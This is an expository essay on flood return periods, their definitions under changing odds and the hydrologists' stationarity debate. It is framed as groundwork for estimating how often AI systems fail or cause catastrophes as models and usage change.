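# Return Periods for AI Catastrophes When Models and Usage Keep Changing

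## What is a return period, and what does it assume?

A return period is the average time between events of at least a given severity. Hydrologists use it to express how rare a flood is. Their best-known example, the "100-year flood", is a flow that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. In the 1960s, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) recounts in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US government made that flood the basis of its National Flood Insurance Program, because 1% seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency draws its floodplain maps to the same measure, and insurers use the maps to set rates, according to the hydrologist Robert Mace (2021), in *What's a 100-year flood?*

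A return period is the average time between events, although the name suggests a regular schedule. In 98 years of records for the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found that the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10.

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) would like similar figures for how often a system will fail and how often a failure will end in disaster. Whether such figures can mean anything depends on how a return period is calculated and what it assumes, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

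### From yearly odds to an average wait

Write p for the yearly probability, the chance of at least one event in a given year (hydrologists call it the annual exceedance probability). Suppose that p is the same every year and that earlier years have no bearing on later ones. The first event then falls in year k only if k − 1 years pass without an event and the next year brings one. With W for the waiting time in years, the probability of that is

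P(W = k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p

Statisticians call this the geometric distribution. Kottegoda (1980), in *Statistical treatment of floods*, gets its average by summing k × P(W = k) over every possible k, but there is a shortcut. Call the average wait m. One year always passes. With probability p the event comes in that year and the wait is over. With probability 1 − p nothing comes, and the observer is back at the starting point with, on average, another m years to go. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which rearranges to m = 1/p. This is the return period:

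T = 1/p

A yearly probability of 1% gives a return period of 100 years, and 0.2% gives 500. Many textbooks use p for the probability of no event, so they write the return period as 1/(1 − p). The return period is an average, and individual waits vary widely around it. For a 100-year flood, the standard deviation of the wait is about 99.5 years, and half of all waits end within 69 years.

A homeowner usually wants a different number, the chance of at least one flood before the mortgage ends. This is the risk over a stated period: the probability of at least one event between two named dates. Engineers who design a dam or a bridge call it the risk of failure over the design life. The chance that n years all pass without an event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

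risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 100-year flood and a 30-year mortgage, that is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over 100 years it is about 63%.

| Return period | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 500 years | 2.0% | 5.8% | 18% |

The 63% is nearly the same for any long return period, because (1 − 1/T)^T settles close to 0.37 as T grows. Kottegoda gives the example of 100 centuries, of which about 37 would see no 100-year flood, another 37 would see exactly one, and the remaining 26 or so would see two or more. The formula can also be used to find the return period that matches a chosen level of risk. Keeping the risk at 1% over 30 years requires protection against roughly the 3,000-year flood, while keeping it at 1% per year requires protection against only the 100-year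 flood.

### Two averages that need not agree

The derivation above measured the wait from now until the next event. Engineers also use "return period" for the average gap between events. Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *Hundred years of return period*, note that hydrologists use both definitions, and that the two are equal when years are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no year influences another and every year has the same odds of an event. The expected wait is then the same whether we start counting on an ordinary day or just after a flood.

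When events cluster, the average wait for the next one no longer matches the average gap between them. A river might flood five years in a row, stay within its banks for 45, and then repeat the pattern. It would flood in 5 years out of every 50, so a year picked at random would have a 10% chance of a flood. Four of the gaps between floods would last one year and the fifth 46, for an average of 10. But a family that moved in at the end of a randomly chosen year would wait almost 22 years on average, because most possible moving dates fall inside the long gap.

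In real rivers, wet years tend to follow wet years, so the years are not independent. Volpi and colleagues proved that the average gap between events is still 1/p even when years are dependent, as long as the underlying probability stays the same. But the average wait grows. In a model where each year's flow was very strongly correlated with the last (a coefficient of 0.99), the wait for an event with a return period of about 5 years was roughly eight times the average gap. The chance of a second event within one return period of the first also rose, to about 90% in the most extreme case they show, compared with roughly 63% for rare events in independent years. They found that these differences were small to negligible when the correlation was below about 0.5, so engineers can ignore them for many rivers. Dependence matters more where one cause can set off a run of events.

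A third reading of the return period requires fewer assumptions. Stedinger, Vogel and Foufoula-Georgiou note in *Frequency Analysis of Extreme Events* that the *expected number* of T-year floods in any T-year period is exactly one, provided that the distribution of floods does not change during the period. This holds even if the floods come in clusters, whereas reading the return period as an average wait of T years also requires the floods to be independent.

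Reliability engineers, who study how long components last, describe the same thing with the hazard rate, which is based on the chance of the event in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the hazard rate as the limit of that conditional chance, divided by the length of the interval, as the interval shrinks to zero. It also lists an older name, "force of mortality". A person's hazard of dying rises with age, so the number of years already survived matters. With constant odds, the hazard stays the same over time, so neither ten dry years nor a recent flood changes the chance of a flood next year. For rare events, the hazard per year and the yearly probability are almost equal.

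### Where the idea comes from, and the condition attached to it

Nineteenth-century-style flood formulas estimated the size of a very large flood but not how often to expect one. *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods* (Benson, 1962) describes the earliest kind, in which an engineer raised the area that drained into a river to some power and multiplied it by a coefficient that depended on the region and the engineer's judgment. Statistical methods arrived around 1914. Kottegoda credits the term "return period" to the American engineer Weston Fuller, who published a paper that year. Fuller (1914) observed that extraordinary floods are rare on any one river but happen on some river every year, and concluded that their past frequency gives the best indication of what to expect.

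That conclusion depends on the future resembling the past. In *The Return Period of Flood Flows*, the mathematician Emil Gumbel (1941) required that there be "no systematical change of climate and no important change in the basin" during both the years of record and the years of the forecast. In the passage that Volpi and colleagues quote, he says forecasts are possible only under these conditions.

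This condition is now called stationarity. A process is stationary if the probability distribution behind the events stays the same over time, and nonstationary if it changes. Individual years can still differ widely. A stationary river can have a disastrous spring followed by a decade of drought, just as a fair die can show three sixes in a row. Standard procedures for estimating T-year events assume stationarity, as Clarke (2002) notes for the widely used Gumbel distribution in *Fitting and testing the significance of linear trends in Gumbel-distributed data*.

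For rivers, ordinary changes violate the condition that the odds stay the same each year. USGS lists new reservoirs, changes in land use, paving that stops rain from soaking into the ground, and long-term climate patterns, any of which can alter the size of the 100-year flood. Mace reports that updated rainfall statistics for the area around Austin, Texas, moved part of the 500-year floodplain into the 100-year floodplain, which meant that thousands of people faced far more risk than they had realised. When the odds do change, the average time to the next event no longer equals one divided by this year's probability, and hydrologists disagree about which of the two, if either, to keep as the definition of a return period.

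Even under stationarity, engineers have to estimate p from the highest flow of each year, and the records are short. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS's 90% confidence interval for the crest of the 100-year flood was 20.6 to 22.85 feet, which corresponds to flows of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. Benson complained that published reports gave figures for 1,000-year and even 10,000-year floods based on less than 50 years of data. To estimate such rare floods, an engineer has to assume a mathematical shape for the rare end of the distribution. Benson's group plotted about 100 of the longest American records against several candidate shapes, and none fitted consistently across the country.

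### Counting by the year or by the use

Flood frequency is measured per year because the river is always there. Calendar time is a poor measure for many other hazards. A driver's yearly number of crashes depends heavily on how far they drive, so safety researchers often count crashes per mile. The general term for the denominator is exposure, which means the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as miles, flights or hours of operation. The *Failure Rate* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, says that in practice a failure rate is the number of failures relative to operating time, and that units of use can sometimes replace time.

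For AI systems, the natural unit of use is often the query, a single request to a model, such as a question typed into a chatbot. The per-query rate is the share of queries in which a defined failure occurs. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long job in many steps, the whole task may be a better unit.

Multiplying a per-query failure rate by the number of queries in a year gives the expected number of failures that year. If a hypothetical failure occurs once in 100 million queries, a service that handles a million queries a day will have one every 100 days on average. If usage grows tenfold, the average gap shrinks to 10 days, even though the model is no worse. The per-query rate is steadier in this example, but only the yearly figure estimates how many failures will occur, and it depends on a forecast of usage.

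### Frequencies for AI systems

A *model version* is one fixed set of the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A *deployment* is a version in service, together with its operator's instructions, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, its tools and its users. Two deployments of the same version can therefore fail at quite different rates, and a developer can change a deployment's failure rate overnight by adjusting a filter, without changing the model.

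A *failure* is any defined unwanted behaviour of an AI system. A chatbot fails if it invents a legal citation or gives a stranger working instructions for making a nerve agent. A *catastrophe* is an outcome above a stated threshold of deaths or losses, such as a thousand deaths. Most failures don't cause one. For the nerve agent instructions to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to want to use them, obtain the materials, succeed in the chemistry and escape notice. In flood hydrology, too, the probability of an event doesn't measure its harm. Volpi and colleagues note that researchers use "risk" for the chance of exceeding a threshold, even though it takes no account of damage. Hydrologists can at least estimate that chance from many recorded floods. AI failures are common enough to count in tests, but the catastrophes that people worry about most have never happened.

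Developers, regulators and insurers all have practical reasons to want a frequency. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs to know if some dangerous failure is rare enough to tolerate, which is hard to discuss without a number. A regulator could set a ceiling and check developers against it, much as the American flood programme settled on 1%. An insurer cannot price a policy without estimating how often claims will arrive and how large they will be.

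They all need a number that will still hold after they act on it. Rivers mostly change slowly enough that engineers can learn something about the next 30 years from a record of the last 50. An AI developer may replace a model version within months, adjust the safeguards in between, and see usage multiply over the same period. Calling a failure of that system a "once in 100 years" event describes its frequency over a century, though the system will be in service for perhaps one year. Can the frequency of AI failures, per query or per year, have a definite meaning while models, safeguards and usage keep changing? And can it be extended to catastrophes, which have no recorded cases to count?

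## What does "once in 100 years" mean when the odds change every year?

"Once in 100 years" can mean a 1% chance this year, an average wait of 100 years, or one event expected per century. These meanings are equivalent when the odds are constant. When the odds change from year to year, each implies a different risk, as Olsen, Lambert and Haimes (1998) warned designers of flood defences in *Risk of Extreme Events Under Nonstationary Conditions*. They added that the risk in some future year could greatly exceed the average over a project's life.

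Hydrologists have proposed several ways to define a return period when the odds change. To compare them, we can write p_t for the probability of an event in year t, counting the current year as year 1. The event is defined by the same severity threshold every year, such as a particular mark on a bridge that a river rises above, and the formulas assume that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next.

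### This year's odds

The simplest option is a snapshot, which divides one by the odds of whichever year is in question:

T_t = 1/p_t

This is the average wait if the conditions of year t lasted forever. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of a flood with a return period of 100 years in the climate of 2015, 90 years in that of 2065 and 70 years in that of 2100. Some real rivers have changed far more. *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends* (Calvani and Perona, 2026) cites a finding by Villarini and colleagues (2009) that the return period of a flood of a fixed size can range from thousands of years to less than a decade.

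An engineer can also hold the odds at 1% and calculate how large a flood has those odds in each year. TU Delft's lecture notes *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* call this size the effective return level. Where floods are growing, the effective return level of the "100-year flood" rises every year.

A snapshot of one year's odds suits decisions that people can revise annually, such as setting an insurance premium. It is much less useful for building a dike, which will stand at the same height for decades. Rootzén and Katz liken designing for a yearly figure to redefining the floodplain every year.

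### The expected waiting time

The expected waiting time is the average time until the first event, computed from odds that may change each year. The equation for constant odds, m = 1 + (1 − p)m, puts the observer back at the starting point after each year without an event. With changing odds, the observer has moved on to a year with different odds. Call the average wait at the start of year t m_t. Then

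m_t = 1 + (1 − p_t) × m_(t+1)

Substituting the same expression for m_2, then for m_3 and so on, gives the expected waiting time from today:

T = 1 + (1 − p_1) + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3) + …

In compact form,

T = 1 + Σ (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each product is the chance that k years pass without an event. If p is the same every year, the terms form a geometric series that sums to 1/p, the ordinary return period.

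Olsen and colleagues proposed this definition for changing conditions, and *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk for Nonstationary Hydrologic Extreme Events* (Salas and Obeysekera, 2014) gives the formula. Falling odds lengthen the expected wait. Suppose an event has a 20% chance this year, and the chance drops by two percentage points a year until it reaches 10% and stays there. The expected wait is about 7.7 years. This is between the 5 years expected at a constant 20% chance and the 10 years expected at a constant 10% chance, because the event may well happen before the odds have finished falling.

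Even a slow rise in the odds makes the expected wait much shorter. Suppose the odds start at 1% and grow by one-hundredth of their value each year, so that next year's chance is 1.01%. They would take 70 years to double, but the expected wait is only about 60 years, compared with 100 if the odds stayed at 1%, because the later years of a long wait are more dangerous. If the odds grow by 5% a year instead, the expected wait is about 31 years.

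When the odds change, the return period also depends on the date from which it is calculated. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) writes it as a function of that initial date. Two engineers who study the same bridge ten years apart will get different return periods even if they agree about the odds in every year. When the odds are constant, the date makes no difference and can be left out.

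### The period with one expected event

A third definition starts from counting. The expected number of events over several years is the sum of the yearly probabilities, so the return period can be the length of time over which that sum reaches one:

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T = 1

Parey and colleagues (2007) used this approach for extreme temperatures in France. In a related paper quoted by Rootzén and Katz, Laurent and Parey (2007) define the 100-year temperature as the level that temperatures should reach or exceed on an average of one day over the next 100 years of hot seasons. If p is constant, the sum is T × p, so T is again 1/p.

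This definition is more practical than the expected waiting time because it requires forecasts only up to the end of the period, whereas the expected waiting time depends on the odds in every future year.

The drawback, according to Rootzén and Katz, is that the definition fixes the risk along with the period. As long as each year's odds p are small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of no event in T years is about e raised to minus the sum of the yearly odds. The definition sets that sum to one, so the chance of at least one event is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, whatever the trend, just as with constant odds. Rootzén and Katz call this figure "completely unacceptable" where one event would be a catastrophe, though a city might accept a 63% chance that its storm drains overflow at some point in a century.

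### Fixing the risk between two dates

Rootzén and Katz's own proposal starts with the two things that a builder can choose: the years in which a structure will be in service, and the chance of failure that its owners will accept over those years. For a period of n years with changing odds, the risk is

risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

This is the usual formula for the risk over a stated period, with a different p for each year. The *design life level* is the severity that has a chosen probability of being exceeded at least once during the period. Rootzén and Katz give examples such as "The 2015–2064 5% highest water level is 11.5 m." A dike built to withstand exactly 11.5 metres would have a 1 in 20 chance of flooding at least once in that period.

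The 11.5 metres comes from a hypothetical dike at which the typical yearly high water and its variability each grow every year by 0.2% of their starting values. An engineer who assumed that the climate of 2015 would persist could aim for the same 5% risk by designing for the 975-year flood, since 1 − (1 − 1/975)^50 is 5%. That flood reaches only 10.9 metres, so the dike would be 60 centimetres too low. A dike with the same permitted risk that entered service in 2065 would need to withstand 12.6 metres. A structure's risk therefore depends on which years it is in service as well as how many.

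Rootzén and Katz reject expected waiting time as a measure, and they use the same dike to show why. If the trend continued indefinitely, the average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres would be 251 years. If the trend stopped in 2064, it would be 788 years. The two cases differ only after the dike has been retired, so the risk over its life is 5% in both, even though the average wait is about three times as long in the second.

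Another option is the *minimax design life level*, the severity at which the risk stays below a chosen limit in every year of the period. For the hypothetical dike, a limit of 0.1% in any year between 2015 and 2064 requires a height of 12.0 metres. The yearly limit prevents a low average from hiding a dangerous final decade. Rootzén and Katz found such a rise in risk when they modelled unusually warm winters in Fort Collins, Colorado. They estimated a 10% chance of at least one winter between 2021 and 2100 in which the temperature never fell to 24°F. Nearly all of that risk came late in the period. The chance was negligible in 2021 and 2.1% in 2100, so no single yearly probability could describe both years.

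Engineers still use this approach. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) applies a version of it to offshore wind farms along the French coast. A turbine designed to a 1% yearly risk under constant conditions has about a 74% chance of surviving a 30-year life, because 0.99^30 is 0.74. The paper keeps that 74% as the target and solves for the sea conditions that meet it when the yearly odds change. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) interprets the result as describing the worst event within a planning horizon, which complements the yearly probability. The hydrologist Francesco Serinaldi has gone further and argued for dropping return periods altogether.

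A design life level still requires a forecast of p for each year of the period, and the forecast may be poor. For heavy winter rain at Manjimup in Western Australia, where the climate has been getting drier, Rootzén and Katz estimated that the 5% level for 2011–2060 was 121 millimetres in a day. The standard error was 36 millimetres, which covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample and assumes that the shape of the trend is right. A straight line and a curve may fit the past almost equally well but diverge later. Rootzén and Katz have no general rule for choosing between them. They suggest testing how much the answer changes under different assumptions, accepting less risk when the models are doubtful, and planning from the start to revise both the estimate and the structure.

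### An event whose odds double every year

The trends in these hydrological examples are mostly gentle. The definitions are easier to tell apart when change is much faster. Such change is relevant to AI because growth in usage can multiply the yearly number of failures even if the failure rate per query stays the same.

An event with a 0.1% chance of happening this year is a "1,000-year" event based on this year's odds alone. If those odds double every year, they reach 51.2% in the tenth year, and the event is certain to happen by the eleventh. The table compares this event with one whose odds stay at 0.1% and one whose odds start at 1% and halve every year.

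| Measure | 0.1% every year | 0.1%, doubling yearly | 1%, halving yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot in the first year | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Expected waiting time | 1,000 years | 9.4 years | infinite |
| Period with one expected event | 1,000 years | about 10 years | none |
| Risk over the first five years | 0.5% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

In the doubling case, the snapshot and the expected wait differ by a factor of more than 100. The chance of getting through one year without an event is 0.999, through two years 0.999 × 0.998, and through five years 0.969. It then falls quickly, to 0.57 after nine years and 0.28 after ten. Adding the chances for every year, plus 1 for the start, gives an expected wait of 9.4 years. The yearly odds add up to 0.51 over nine years and 1.02 over ten, so the expected-count definition gives about 10 years.

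The average wait is 9.4 years, but the chance of an event within the next five years is only 3.1%, and there is a 77% chance that the first event falls in the ninth, tenth or eleventh year. A reader used to constant odds would take "once in 9.4 years" to mean a chance of about 11% every year, and therefore a 43% chance within five years. Rootzén and Katz explain that the average wait determines the chance of every possible wait when the odds are constant, but that many different patterns of risk can share the same average when the odds change.

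The average wait also depends on what happens in the distant future. Suppose the doubling stops after the fifth year and the odds stay at 1.6%. The five-year risk is still 3.1%, but the expected wait rises from 9.4 years to about 66. Estimating the expected wait therefore requires predicting whether the doubling will continue, which someone responsible only for the first five years doesn't need to know.

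The matching method used in the French wind farm study could convert the five-year risk back into a return period. A constant yearly probability of 0.62% would also produce a 3.1% risk over five years, so the event is equivalent to a 161-year event for that period. Over the first ten years, though, the risk is 72%, which matches a constant yearly probability of 12% and a return period of about 8 years. A converted return period is therefore meaningless without the dates it covers.

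### An event whose odds halve every year

Falling odds cause a different problem, which is that the event may never happen. In the last column of the table, the chance of the event is 1% this year and halves every year after that, as it might if engineers kept strengthening a flood defence. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, the yearly chances add up to 2% over the whole future, and the chance that the event ever happens is just under 2%.

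The other 98% of the time, the event never happens, so the average wait is infinite. The expected-count definition has no solution either, because the expected number of events never exceeds 0.02 and so never reaches one. The snapshot gives 100 years in the first year, 200 in the second, and more than 100,000 by the eleventh. The risk is still easy to describe with a probability and a date, as 1.9% over the first five years and almost nothing afterwards. If the event does happen, it comes after about two years on average.

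An infinite average might seem to mean that an event is very unlikely, but that isn't so. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023), which deals with the loads that structures must withstand, notes that an event can have an infinite return period and still be likely within a finite time. The odds need not fall fast for this to happen. Imagine a 100-year event that becomes a 101-year event next year, a 102-year event the year after, and so on. The chance that n years pass without it works out as

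(99/100) × (100/101) × (101/102) × … = 99/(99 + n)

The probability that the event has not yet happened is exactly one half after 99 years. It falls towards zero as n grows, so the event is certain to happen eventually. But it falls so slowly that the sum in the waiting time formula grows without limit, so the expected wait is infinite. For the same event, the expected-count definition gives about 171 years and the snapshot definition gives 100 years.

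One way to avoid infinite averages is to use a quantile of the waiting time, meaning the date by which an event's cumulative probability reaches a chosen level. The 2023 paper includes this among its criteria. If the chosen level is 5%, the doubling event reaches it in the sixth year, as does the event whose return period grows by a year each year. The event with halving odds never reaches it. All three answers are clear, and "never" is informative. A quantile also depends only on the odds up to the date it gives, so it doesn't require a forecast beyond that date.

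### How slowly must the odds change for a snapshot to work?

If the odds hardly change, the snapshot and the expected wait should be almost equal, and there is little point in doing the longer calculation. Calvani and Perona set out to find how slow the change has to be, partly because computing the expected wait can take anything from tens to thousands of terms before the sum settles down. For a sum like this, computing time seems a minor problem compared with forecasting the odds in a later year for each term.

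They call a process *weakly non-stationary* if its snapshot return period changes by no more than a set amount each year:

|change in T per year| ≤ a

Both sides are in years per year, so a has no units. With a = 0.05, the return period of a 100-year event can fall to 99.95 years next year, but no lower. Calvani and Perona derived how quickly the average size, variability or frequency of events can change without breaking this limit, for events that follow the standard extreme-value distributions. For a 100-year event, when a = 0.05, the frequency can grow by only about 0.05% a year.

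They then compared the snapshot with the full expected waiting time. The error was largest at the start, and it grew with a. With the best value they tested, a = 0.05, it was roughly 5% for all the initial return periods they tried. A short calculation shows why the two figures match. If the return period shrinks steadily by a years every year, the average wait from today is very nearly

T/(1 + a)

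The snapshot T is therefore too long by a fraction a, whether T is 20 years or 200. If the return period lengthens steadily instead, the average wait is T/(1 − a), which becomes infinite when a reaches 1 and the return period grows by a year every year. Calvani and Perona used a = 1 for many of their illustrations, but that limit is too loose to keep the snapshot close to the expected wait. When the return period is shrinking, the snapshot at a = 1 is twice the expected wait.

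Accuracy within 5% requires the return period to change very slowly. In Rootzén and Katz's hypothetical flood example, the return period falls from 100 years to 90 over half a century, or 0.2 years per year. This is four times the limit, and if the return period kept shrinking at that pace, the average wait would be about 83 years. An engineer might reasonably accept an error of that size, because the confidence intervals on flood estimates are already wide. The test is useful because it indicates roughly how large the error will be without the full calculation.

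A process can also pass the test now and fail it later. In one hypothetical forecast for a 25-year event, Calvani and Perona found that the average trend stayed within the limit for about 13 years, even with *a* = 1. Because the forecast was uncertain, they could give only a probability that the snapshot would still be valid at any later date.

The doubling event exceeds the limit of 0.05 immediately. Its snapshot return period falls from 1,000 years in the first year to 500 in the second, a change 10,000 times the limit. It stays over the limit as the odds rise. Even between the tenth year and the eleventh, the snapshot falls from about 2 years to about 1. The halving event also exceeds the limit, because its return period lengthens by 100 years in the first year and the increase doubles each year after that. For changes this fast, "once in 1,000 years" accurately states that this year's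 chance is 0.1%, but it doesn't predict how long the wait will be.

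## Why do hydrologists disagree about return periods and changing odds?

All of these definitions need a forecast of each year's probability. Hydrologists disagree about whether that forecast should use changing or constant odds, and about whether a return period is worth calculating from it at all. A view on one question doesn't settle the other. Rootzén and Katz reject the average wait as a measure and Olsen and colleagues keep it, though both teams model changing odds. Serinaldi wants to drop return periods, and also thinks constant odds are often the safer assumption for a river.

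### "Stationarity is dead"

The first dispute took its present form in 2008, when seven water and climate scientists published *Stationarity is dead* in *Science* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008). They observed that engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems on the idea that nature fluctuates "within an unchanging envelope of variability". They argued that the climate was now changing so much, and in so many places, that planners should stop using this idea as their default. The world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, they noted, and much of it would have to last for decades.

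According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, a press release about the article, they wanted models to synthesise observations and thought models could never replace them. They were therefore not asking engineers to throw away old records. But one of the seven, Zbigniew Kundzewicz, said water managers could now rely much less on past records to predict what was coming.

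Evidence of change is stronger for some hazards than for others. Slater's review of the field, *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, reports that researchers have detected trends in droughts and heatwaves in many places, but that trends in strong winds and storms are less certain.

### A river can drift without its odds changing

Two hydrologists, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, were among the critics. In *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity is Immortal!* (2014), they first complained that people had started using "nonstationary" to mean "changing". In the original mathematical definition, from the 1930s, a process is stationary if the joint probabilities for any set of dates stay the same when all the dates shift by the same amount. This is a condition on the probabilities in a model, so a record that drifts upwards for 50 years doesn't prove that the process is nonstationary.

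A stationary process can drift for that long if it has long memory, which means that the correlation between years fades very slowly as they get further apart. The British engineer Harold Hurst found this pattern in long natural records in 1951, while working on reservoir storage for the Nile. Koutsoyiannis (2011) set out its consequences for water planning in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*. In the standard model, if yearly flows have a standard deviation σ, the average of n years has a standard deviation of

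σ × n^(H − 1)

The Hurst coefficient, H, is 0.5 when years are independent and approaches 1 as the memory gets stronger. With H = 0.5, the average of 50 years typically misses the true long-run average by 0.14σ. With H = 0.8, it typically misses by 0.46σ, so 50 years of data estimate the average about as well as 5 independent years would. Two successive half-centuries can then look like two different climates even though the probabilities never changed. Standard tests for a trend assume independent years, so they often indicate a trend in such a record.

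The second complaint was that a nonstationary model requires the modeller to specify the average or some other statistic as a definite function of time, including for future years. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis accept this when a known cause drives the change and there is data on it, such as the share of a river basin that is paved. Without such a cause, they argue, the modeller has no basis for choosing the function and should treat the unexplained change as extra randomness.

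They illustrate this with an average that itself varies at random. Suppose yearly flows vary around their average with a standard deviation of 30 units, and the average is drawn afresh each year with a standard deviation of 40. The flows as a whole then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50, which is wider than either source of variation would produce alone. This standard deviation is the same every year, so the process is stationary.

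This argument is weaker if conditions wander without returning to a fixed average. In a random walk, each year's average equals last year's plus a random step. Nobody can predict the direction of change, but the range of possible values grows every year, so the process is nonstationary even though no known trend drives it. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis allow nonstationary models as long as some transformation of the process is stationary, and a random walk meets this condition because its yearly steps are stationary. An engineer would still have to plan for a range that widens with time, which a model with constant odds leaves out.

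In a companion paper, *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015), Koutsoyiannis and Montanari gave a procedure for rivers that people have altered. The modeller first adjusts the old observations to the conditions expected in future, for example by estimating how large the floods of the 1950s would have been with today's pavements and drains. The modeller can then fit an ordinary stationary model to the adjusted record.

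The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want to use old data, and both accept that a new city upstream changes the odds of a flood. They disagree about whether to assume constant odds by default and how far to trust climate projections. Milly and colleagues thought that a known cause, global warming, was already changing rivers enough to justify abandoning constant odds. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis replied that unreliable projections add both scatter and systematic error to an estimate. So part of the dispute is an empirical question about how well climate models predict floods on a particular river.

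Some hydrologists now try to simulate the causes of floods. *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non stationary climate* (2026), a European Geosciences Union blog post, describes a method that starts with a weather generator, a program that produces random but realistic sequences of daily weather. A model of the river basin converts several thousand years of this weather into river flows, and the modeller counts the floods. The simulation includes combinations such as a storm on already saturated ground, as often as the simulated weather and basin conditions produce them. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis recommend a similar approach, a model that includes both physical causes and randomness. The result still depends on whether the generated weather resembles future weather.

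### What a trend costs

Even when the odds really are changing, a model with constant odds may predict better than one with a trend. If the trend is right, including it reduces the forecast's bias, or systematic error. But a trend model estimates more quantities from the same short record, and each extra quantity adds variance, making the forecast more sensitive to which years happen to be in the record. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis want engineers to compare the two effects before choosing a model, partly because uncertain estimates make structures more expensive.

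An example shows how large the effect can be. Three engineers have the same 50-year record of independent years with standard deviation σ, and each predicts the average level 25 years after the record ends. The first uses the plain average of the record. The second fits a straight line and extends it for 25 years. The third fits the same line but assumes that conditions will stay at its value in the final year of the record. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each prediction as a multiple of σ.

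| What is really happening | Plain average | Line, held at its last value | Line, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Rise of 0.02σ a year, which continues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Rise of 0.02σ a year, which stops when the record ends | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Extending the line is the best choice only in the second row, and only by a small margin. In the third row it is worse than ignoring the trend. If the trend continues, extending the line beats the plain average only when the true slope is larger than the standard error of the estimated slope. For this record, that means a rise of at least about half a standard deviation over the 50 years. Long memory would raise that threshold further.

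Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) made the same case in *Stationarity is undead* by adding confidence intervals to three published analyses of American rivers (Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey). They concluded that when a modeller chooses the form of a trend by fitting it to the data, uncertainty about that form can cancel any gain in accuracy. A trend model also assumes that the same form will hold for the whole life of the structure, and a badly chosen form can give physically impossible predictions. For cases where modellers can't derive the trend from a known mechanism, Serinaldi and Kilsby recommended a stationary model with error bars wide enough to allow for correlation between years.

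That advice also has a drawback, because wider error bars around a constant estimate are centred on the wrong value if the odds are rising. The second row of the table shows how large the error can become. Blum (2019), who studied low river flows, writes that the whole record should give the most accurate estimate if conditions have stayed the same, but is likely to give a biased one if they have changed.

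### Testing trend models on American rivers

Hydrologists can test these predictions by hiding part of a record. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, fitted models to the first half of each of 1,250 American records of annual peak flows and used the second half to judge the predictions. All the models used the log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard shape for floods in the United States. The stationary model's settings were constant, while the nonstationary model's settings followed a trend. The researchers either extended that trend through the second half or froze the settings at their values at the end of the first half, which they called an updated stationary model.

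The stationary model gave the best predictions overall, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. But where people had physically changed the river basin during the first half of the record, the updated stationary model did much better than the other two. Luke and colleagues recommended the updated model for estimating current flood risk in such basins. The third row of the table above suggests a reason. A new dam or suburb moves the odds to a new level, where they may then stay, so the old average is out of date and the extended trend overshoots.

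The result is good evidence against predicting floods by extending past trends. It is weaker evidence that the odds will stay constant, because the test covers only changes that had already reached these rivers. If warming speeds up, assuming constant odds could work less well over the next 50 years than over the last 50. The test also provides little evidence about very rare floods. In half of a 100-year record, a 100-year flood occurs 0.5 times on average, so a comparison on any single river depends mostly on ordinary floods.

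A newer study supports updating. Berton and Rahmani (2025), in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, analysed 84 American river gauges, each with more than 100 years of data. At 18 of them, people had barely disturbed the river. The researchers used a statistical test to look for a date at which each record shifted, and where they found one, they fitted separate distributions to the years before and after. They concluded that the more uniform segment gave more reliable estimates than the whole record, though only for floods up to about the 25-year flood. The recent segment gave the larger floods at most of the undisturbed sites, but the older segment did at several of the disturbed ones. Unlike Luke and colleagues, they did not test their estimates against later floods. Splitting a record also leaves fewer years on each side, which weakens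 estimates of rare floods the most.

### What American agencies do

US practice for rivers is close to what the critics of trend models want, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to model a change. The federal guidelines for flood frequency, Bulletin 17C (USGS, 2018), assume that flood odds don't change over time. They allow an engineer to use time-varying parameters when there is enough scientific evidence to quantify the effect of a changing climate, provided that the engineer documents and justifies the method.

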